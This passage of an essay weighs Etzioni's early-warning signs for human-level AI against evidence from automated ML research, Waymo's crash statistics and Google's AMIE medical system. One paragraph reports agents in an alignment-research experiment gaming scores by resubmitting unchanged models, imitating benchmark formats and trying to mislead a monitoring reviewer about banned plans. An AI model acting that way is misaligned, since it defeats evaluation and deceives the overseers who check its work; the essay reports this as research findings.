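### From searching for algorithms to writing papers

Even in 2020, people did a little less by hand than Etzioni suggested. Researchers had programs that searched for good network designs, optimization methods and loss functions, although hardly anyone had tried to automate the definition of the problem. One of the most ambitious, AutoML-Zero, appeared within weeks of his article. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google started with a population of empty programs and a set of basic mathematical operations. The search repeatedly copied one of the better programs, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program. It eventually rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them. But people still formulated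 the problem, since the researchers supplied the labeled images and the score. The search automated more of what Etzioni called the last mile.

The same was true of MLE-bench, a test for agents that OpenAI researchers built from 75 past competitions on the website Kaggle and published in 2024. The best agent earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9 percent of them. Kaggle organizers write the problem statement, label the training data and fix the scoring rule before anyone enters, so an agent could have won gold in all 75 without meeting Etzioni's condition.

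The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, proposes a hypothesis, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper. The second version, from April 2025, no longer needed human-written code templates. Sakana submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed with the organizers beforehand. That paper tested an extra term in the loss function, meant to help networks combine familiar pieces in new ways, and reported that the term did not help. The system had therefore formulated its own loss function, though not a useful one. People chose the broad topic and the three papers to submit, and workshops have lower standards than the main conference.

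AI progressed quickly on more routine research work. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, AI systems could reproduce published results about 20 percent of the time on a benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. The report also cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that the language model Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tests could measure.

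### Agents that retrain other models

The most detailed evidence on Etzioni's middle steps comes from an experiment on misbehaving language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, a team of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had to retrain a small open model to reduce that misbehavior.

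Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing its results. The paper had to state the training objective, the loss, the data, and how the agent had built the data. Monitoring models checked the code against the paper and rejected any method that used benchmark questions or copied the behavior of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, a separate program scored it, and the agent posted the result and started again.

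For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the new model achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting a benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

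For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents had no information about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimize only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each took up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues say that it is not a direct contest.

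They also ran a fairer test of whether agents need people to suggest a direction. In 30 new runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance about where to start made no measurable difference within a problem that people had already defined. The agents were not especially original, though. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier published work.

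In a further experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could only create training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on a behavioral audit to 65 percent. The released version scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, so the result does not show that 2,400 examples can replace the company's training.

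Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods (2.4 percent) for cheating. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built data that imitated the benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Such cheating becomes more serious as agents take over formulating problems, because an agent that writes its own objective can make the problem easier instead of solving it.

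The agents chose the data, the labels and the loss hundreds of times, while people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues propose this division of labor, and they acknowledge that without a benchmark for a failure, the agents would have nothing to optimize. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) makes the same point about safety research in general. Agents can take over "number-go-up tasks", which have a score that anyone can check, but researchers still have to decide which scores are worth raising and why.

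### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

People prepare the environment for experiments like these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much agents do in the company's ordinary work. By its estimate, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

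IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale, which resembles the levels used for self-driving cars, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

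The 26 percent figure is less reliable than it looks, because Claude both gathered the evidence and graded it. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also overstate the change in ability. A category counts as AI-led only once it passes a certain grade, so a moderate improvement can move many categories past that grade at about the same time. The estimate is good evidence that agents now plan and carry out a large part of machine-learning work, but not that they choose the goals, because somebody has already decided what to do when a task starts with a high-level instruction.

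Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

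Anthropic has its own canary, an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Although Anthropic had set the threshold in advance and the reviewers had seen its private records, they could not say for certain whether the models had crossed it, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky predicted for warning signs.

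### Choosing what to work on

"Research taste" is the judgment that goes into picking a problem, designing experiments and interpreting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two. It separated judgment from programming by having the model under test only describe experiments in words, while a second model, the same one in every attempt, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The eight tasks included selecting training data and defending a model against hostile prompts, and 24 experts attempted them under the same conditions.

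The main measure was how much computing a participant needed to reach a given score. If the best expert on a task needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' multiplier had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, which suit agents.

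Anthropic's report of June 2026 offers similar evidence. According to gentic.news, the company compared the next step a model proposed in research sessions with the one a person had chosen. The model's step was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent the following April. Anthropic still considered people better at deciding which problems matter and noticing when an approach has reached a dead end.

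Models do much worse when they have to judge a research idea before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced AI safety researchers rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. Its test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for a human researcher.

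With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed every time would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5's score is only at the edge of what guessing could produce. The gap between the model and the researchers is harder to explain by luck. The model may also have sometimes been right when the researchers were wrong, since the test measures agreement with the researchers' preferences, not which proposals would succeed.

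*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six AI models, written from the literature as it stood in 2025, with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The models chose tasks and methods that researchers went on to use, but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts rated the proposals without knowing which came from AI, and the AI proposals compared least favorably with the real papers on expected success. Those that resembled no human paper did worst of all, which suggests that they were weaker ideas rather than opportunities people had overlooked.

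In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading scholar. The newest models designed better studies than the scholar had, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This seems to conflict with *IdeaTaste*, where models were good at finding directions and weak on the details, but the two tests set different standards for a direction. A model can match the topics a field will take up next by following its trends, but to improve on a leading scholar's questions, it must judge which topics deserve the effort.

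The difference between the good results and the bad ones is mostly feedback. In TasteVal and in Chen and colleagues' experiment, an agent could try something, see a score within hours and try again. On TASTE, a model had to judge an idea without seeing any results.

### What would change AI researchers' minds

In August and September 2025, Severin Field asked AI researchers what they would take as a sign that AI was automating their field. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on the 25 interviews. Eleven participants worked or had worked at leading AI companies. The sample is not representative, since 182 people were invited and some participants came through recommendations. But the answers are useful because participants gave them before most of the evidence above existed.

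Eight people named coding ability. A professor said that 10,000 lines of entirely correct code would be a milestone, because a model that could write them could rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. AI systems have since written computer-checked proofs far longer than that. A company researcher's milestone was agents that could complete 40-hour tasks. METR's figure for Mythos Preview is below 40 hours, but it is a minimum from a test that had nearly reached the limit of what it could measure, and stronger models have followed.

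Other milestones were closer to Etzioni's canary. A doctoral student wanted an AI to propose a new paradigm for post-training and verify it on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Post-training is the stage in which developers shape a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. In week-long runs, Chen and colleagues' agents reduced all ten failures at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. But their methods in the main experiment were mostly variations on known ones, so the requirement for a new paradigm has not been met.

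A researcher at a nonprofit proposed a tenfold increase in AI researchers' productivity as a canary. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median estimate was about fourfold, though people can easily misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. Another participant would take the idea of runaway AI progress more seriously if models became better at evaluating research ideas, especially in fields they had not trained on. Fable 5 was still well short of the researchers on TASTE.

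Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce plenty of both. The evidence from 2026 supports them. A forecaster among the participants also described a problem with any threshold for action: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it should reveal. Etzioni's canary has this problem too, because the parts that are easiest to check, the labels and the loss function, were the first that agents could do.

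### The weak and the strong reading

Etzioni's condition is met on the weak reading, in which a person supplies the goal and the system turns it into a learning problem. Chen and colleagues' agents received a description of a failure and the names of some benchmarks, and worked out the training data, the labels and the loss themselves. The benchmarks still left much of the learning problem to the agents, which never saw the test questions, because a scoring method does not determine what a system should train on. A Kaggle competition would have left them less to do, since it comes with labeled examples.

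On the strong reading, the system must also choose what to learn, and this condition is partly met. Agents label the data and write the loss function, which is much of what Etzioni asked for. They also choose questions within a topic that people give them, as The AI Scientist did. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a similar system, AutoDiscovery, which was built by Etzioni's former institute, AI2, and generates and tests hypotheses. But people still decide which broad problems are worth solving, and the tests of research taste suggest that models would often decide badly.

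The strong reading fits Etzioni's words better. Deciding what to learn comes first in his Stanford interview, and his example of a learner driver starts with a motive of her own. So the first canary, as he wrote it, is partly met. The LessWrong critic also seems to have meant the strong version. In 2020 the critic expected no AI to do this "organically" within ten years, a forecast that runs until 2030.

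Under the strong reading, a machine would have its own motive for learning and therefore more autonomy. Etzioni had long insisted that autonomy is different from intelligence and that society can decide how much of it to grant. Companies mostly want agents to work on the companies' problems, so the canary could remain untriggered because developers never ask a system to choose its own goals, even after it has become able to choose them well. For now, the poor result on TASTE suggests that systems also lack this ability, but a future assessor could not conclude that they lack it just because people still set the goals.

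Whether the sign fulfills its purpose depends on how much faster AI will improve now that agents do so much of the research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend for experimental taste into a published forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028, and the probability that improvements in research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that a three-month doubling time, measured over less than a year, will continue, and that eight tasks with quick feedback represent frontier research. The effect will be smaller if progress depends more on choosing the right problems, which is where agents are weakest.

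## Second sign: cars that drive as well as people

Etzioni wrote that companies should deploy limited self-driving cars once they reduce accident rates, but that his second canary will be triggered only when "human-level driving is achieved". He considered driving much harder than earlier AI tasks because a driver makes life-critical decisions in real time, in an unpredictable physical world and among other people. He expected AI to fail catastrophically in unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. *Response to Oren Etzioni* replies to each of the other three canaries but does not address this one.

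Etzioni set no test or deadline for this sign, whereas Rodney Brooks gave dates for his predictions about driverless cars. A lenient reading of the sign requires only that cars crash no more often than people do on the same roads. A strict reading also requires that they can drive wherever and whenever an ordinary license holder can. Etzioni's remark about limited cars favors the strict reading.

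### Where the car can drive, and who helps it

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. Level 4 is the highest level in use today. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes a Level 4 vehicle as responsible for the entire driving task, with no need for a human driver, but only under specified conditions. A Level 5 vehicle would have no such restriction.

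Those conditions make up the operational design domain, the places, roads and weather in which the system is supposed to work. A Level 4 car has to avoid leaving its domain or stop when it reaches the edge. A driver from Phoenix who has never seen an icy road can still rent a car in Denver in January and get by. The strict reading of Etzioni's condition therefore comes close to requiring Level 5.

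Remote assistance complicates both readings. When a car operated by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, encounters a challenging or uncommon situation, its software can request information about the surroundings from a human agent. Waymo says that an independent audit found the program consistent with industry practice and the cars autonomous. The agents advise the software rather than steer the car by remote control, so the software still does the driving. But people are available to help in the kind of unusual situation Etzioni had in mind, and a crash rate reflects the combined performance of the software and the staff.

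### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving project. It opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it served 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026. In Phoenix, its cars covered 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. When its total reached 170 million miles, Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week.

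Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. They were in about 180 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance on comparable streets, or 3.77 per million miles, which makes its rate 82 percent lower. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 percent lower, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

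Waymo's pedestrian results are relevant to Etzioni's wheelchair example. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, while the company estimates that human drivers would have been in more than 90. The figures do not count wheelchair users separately, but cars that often failed to recognize unusual pedestrians would probably have been in more of these crashes.

The improvement was largest where the driver's decisions matter most. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent rarer than for human drivers, while rear-end crashes were only 48 percent rarer, since a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Only one involved a moving Waymo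 running into someone when it might have been partly to blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour.

### The human baseline

Waymo's figures depend on an estimate of how often people would have crashed. The company starts with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where it operates. It then keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because when two human drivers hit each other, both have been in a crash.

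Waymo then makes two adjustments. Drivers never report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, according to a federal estimate, so the company raises the human injury rate to make up for them. It also weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. In simplified form, the baseline is

$$B=\frac{1}{1-0.32}\sum_i w_i\,r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the rate of police-reported injury crashes in area $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

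The weights can matter a lot. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, where they do 80 percent of their driving, so the citywide average is 2.8. If robotaxis drive 75 percent of their miles downtown, the weighted baseline is 5. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 1 would then have a crash rate 80 percent lower than that of people on the same streets, but only 64 percent lower than the city average. The weighted comparison is fairer, but it depends on how well Waymo has modeled the risk of each area.

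Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, took Waymo's mileage from the company but read the federal crash reports themselves. They kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and did not belong to a well-known company. Across all companies, 22 percent of crashes met this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles through 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent).

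Insurance claims are a third kind of evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims against the company with claims against human drivers, including a separate group who drove recent cars. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarizes the largest peer-reviewed study, which Waymo's own researchers wrote.

| Study | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
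| Swiss Re, first study (peer-reviewed) | 3.8 million | Insurance claims | 76% in property damage claims, 100% in injury claims |
| Swiss Re, second study | 25 million | Claims for cars of model years 2018–2021 | 86% in property damage claims, 90% in injury claims |
| Waymo researchers (peer-reviewed) | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes | 85% in suspected serious injuries, 92% in pedestrian crashes |
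| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reported crashes | 68% in all reportable crashes, 81% in injury crashes |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in serious ones |

The studies agree on the overall result but differ on San Francisco. Waymo reports its largest improvement there, 90 percent fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35 percent fewer reportable crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. The studies also use different baselines for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo assumes 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27, which rises only to about 1.9 when corrected for unreported crashes. Much of the remaining gap is probably geographic, since Teoh and colleagues included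 Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weights its baseline toward the dense streets where its cars drive. But even against a baseline of 1.9, Waymo's own injury crash rate in the city, 0.67, would be 64 percent lower, so there is little doubt that it has an advantage, though the size is uncertain.

Driving skill does not explain all of Waymo's advantage in injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, angry or looking at their phones, a bar that Streetsblog USA calls "way too low". Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a service safe. The average is a reasonable standard for Etzioni's purposes, because he asked for human-level driving, not excellent driving. A stricter standard would not necessarily change the answer, because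 Waymo's injury rate is 18 percent of the average and a group of careful drivers would need an even lower rate to beat it.

### What the deaths can prove

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are too rare to support a firm comparison with human drivers. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would lead to about 3.3 deaths. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a personal-injury lawyer's review of federal and police records, lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo through August 2026. Two happened before the end of June, so they fall within the 271.3 million miles.

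In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in another car, as Shaban reported. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after he ran into the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn and a second car hit him. In August 2026, a pedestrian died in Dallas after another car struck him and knocked him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Reyes stresses that nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of the three deaths.

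Two is fewer than 3.3, but chance could easily explain the difference. If a fleet's true average is $\lambda$ fatal crashes over some distance, the probability of seeing two or fewer is

$$P(N\le 2)=e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right),$$

which is 36 percent for $\lambda=3.3$. A fleet exactly as deadly as the national average would do this well more than a third of the time.

The national figure is also the wrong comparison, because it counts deaths, while the Waymo list counts every fatal crash involving its cars, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues' data provide a better one. In the cities they studied, excluding freeways, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes, and the probability of two or fewer would be 6 percent. This is suggestive, but a count of two is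 compatible with a true average from 0.2 to 7.2. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. If it had had no fatal crashes, about 250 million miles would have been enough to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was below 1.2 per 100 million. The comparison of 3 crashes with 58 in the wider category of serious injury or death is much stronger evidence.

### Freeways, snow and stopping in the wrong place

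All of these crash comparisons leave out freeways, which accounted for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways only recently. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) attributes the decision to two incidents. Three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and on Highway 280 a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. The department said that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

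Waymo responded that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these rides in only five areas. Potter notes that this was the second halt of the year in California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

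A learner driver knows to keep out of an area marked off by a row of cones and to stay back from a patrol car weaving across the lanes, so the incidents count against a claim of human-level driving even though nobody was hurt. They also happened in the kind of atypical situation in which Etzioni expected AI to fail, although these failures were not catastrophic.

Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' caution that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The five cities in Waymo's figures get almost no snow, so the data don't cover northern winter driving for either the cars or the human baseline. The figures therefore don't measure how the cars would do on an unmapped mountain road in January, which thousands of ordinary drivers manage every day.

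Waymo's characteristic mistake is stopping where it should not, and crash statistics can miss the crashes that result. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet cleared for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. A driver who tried to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI counts this among its 78 crashes, but the rule Waymo describes for its own comparison would exclude it because nothing touched the Waymo. Police records also leave out human-driven vehicles that were not hit, but people rarely stop in a freeway lane because they have reached the edge of the area where they are allowed to drive.

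Some failures don't involve a crash. In Miami, a Waymo reached the limit of its service area and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes, according to a passenger. The transportation editor Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. In July 2026, CBT News wrote of "a string of recent recalls" and federal scrutiny of specific incidents. Recalls are also common for ordinary cars, so their number is weak evidence of driving ability. But they show that one fault can affect a whole fleet, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people nearby.

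### Tesla and the Chinese services

No other company has published enough to support a similar claim. As of spring 2026, Tesla ran a much smaller robotaxi service in Austin. Tesla had reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none since August, but it removes almost all the important information from its federal crash reports, including the account of what happened. Understanding AI therefore draws no conclusion about the service's safety.

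Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, which could be enough for a serious comparison with human drivers. But China's government releases no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about robotaxi crashes. In early April, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan at about the same time, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. An average crash rate from a normal month would not reveal the risk of many cars failing at once, which human drivers do not pose.

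Waymo's results do not extend to driverless cars in general. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was an earlier American rival. In 2023, one of its driverless cars hit a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that October.

### A narrow way to meet the sign

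Etzioni refused to count AlphaGo's victory as a canary because he credited its engineers. The same objection applies to much of Waymo's success. Its engineers chose the task, mapped the roads, decided where and in what weather the cars may drive, and arranged for staff to help. They also gave the cars senses that people lack. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that driving needs several kinds of sensor because cameras "aren't enough". A person drives with two eyes and a general knowledge of how the world works. More and better sensors can partly replace that knowledge, because a car that measures every object's exact position and speed can avoid a wheelchair without knowing what a wheelchair is.

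Etzioni's other complaint about the games was how much work it takes to carry a success over to something new. Waymo does better than AlphaGo here in one respect. It expanded to San Francisco two years after its public opening in Phoenix and was in 15 metropolitan areas by 2026, so what the system learns in one city evidently helps in another. But each expansion still goes through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, and the task is the same in every city. Nothing in the record suggests that being able to drive in Atlanta brings the system any closer to diagnosing an illness or holding a conversation.

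Someone could reply that driving as well as a person in every situation would take broad understanding, and that Waymo has so far handled only the situations that don't require it. The November incidents give this reply some support. The cars' sensors could presumably detect the cones and patrol cars, so the software more likely misinterpreted what the people who put them there wanted. If most of the remaining failures are of this kind, a car that met the strict condition would be better evidence of general ability than today's robotaxis are. But engineers might still meet the condition piecemeal, with one routine for construction zones and another for police, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell whether they had.

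The second canary is partly met. Waymo's cars crash less often than average human drivers on mapped city streets in mild climates, which meets the lenient reading under those conditions. They do not drive at a human level on freeways, and nobody has shown that they could in snow, on unfamiliar roads, or without remote staff to consult. Etzioni's wording also allows a stricter reading that gives no credit for limited services, and under that reading the canary is not met.

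Waymo's success is weak evidence that human-level AI is near, because engineers could plausibly have achieved it by this route whether or not human-level AI was close. The unmet part of the condition is also weak evidence that human-level AI is not near, since regulators could keep driverless cars off California's freeways even if an AI system matched people at most intellectual work.

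## Third sign: AI that does a doctor's work

In 2020 Etzioni granted that AI could already analyze medical images with superhuman accuracy, but he called this "only a narrow slice of a human doctor's job". To trigger his third canary, an AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors. It would also have to be roughly as capable as human doctors "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances". Unlike a machine taking the full Turing test, it would not have to pass as human.

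*Response to Oren Etzioni* agreed that an AI doctor would show human-level AI to be close, because a doctor has to be good at many different things and at combining them. A system that only diagnoses, however well, would still be narrow. Etzioni wrote about abilities and did not mention licenses, which matters because a system can now have either the ability or the permission to practice without the other.

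### Interviewing actors

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that Google built on its large language models, and it specializes in interviewing patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports its first large trial. Actors played the patients, as they do in some medical exams, so that AMIE and the doctors would face the same cases. AMIE and 20 primary care doctors worked through 159 cases from Canada, Britain and India. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 78 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent for the doctors. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. But the consultations took place by text chat, which suits a language model and is not how doctors normally work.

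A second trial, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), comes closest to testing whether AI can consider complications. AMIE and 21 doctors managed 100 cases over several visits, adjusting treatment as the disease changed. Schaekermann (2026) reports in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* that AMIE matched the doctors in overall management, and that its plans were more precise and closer to official guidelines. The researchers wrote the cases around such guidelines, and AMIE could search hundreds of pages of them, so the test favored a system that follows guidelines closely.

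*Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes a version of AMIE that sees and hears the patient. One agent talks, a second works on the diagnosis in the background, and a third watches for signs such as labored breathing. The researchers divided 300 consultations among this version, a text-only version and ten doctors using the same video link. Reviewers rated the video version on a par with the doctors overall and better at guiding patients through a physical examination. Actors played the patients, which limited the illnesses the researchers could include, because an actor can imitate a limp but not skin turning blue from lack of oxygen.

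### AMIE's first real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) had 100 adults chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic from April to November 2025. AMIE asked about the complaint, summarized what the patient had said so that the patient could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched each chat live, ready to stop it if there was a risk of harm, but no chat had to be stopped. The supervising physician added a remark three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

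A hundred chats without a stop cannot rule out a fairly high rate of dangerous ones. If $p$ is the true probability that a chat needs stopping, the largest value reasonably compatible with this record satisfies

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05,$$

which gives about 3 percent. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 3 percent of those would be about 43.

Eight weeks later, a panel of physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and AMIE's first choice was right in 55. Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

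The comparison was uneven in both directions. The clinicians could read AMIE's chat before the appointment, examine the patient and consult the medical record, while AMIE had only the chat. In 52 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the judgment of the clinician being compared with AMIE. AMIE's accuracy remained high in the other 46. Clinicians compared its summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, while the supervising physicians thought them closer to the work of a resident, a qualified doctor still in training.

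Who was excluded from the study matters more for Etzioni's condition than any of these scores. Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Two such patients, one pregnant and one with a mental health problem, got through anyway because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their record. The researchers reasonably ended both patients' participation, but doctors deal with surprises like that all the time. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger study, which was still running in August 2026.

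### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

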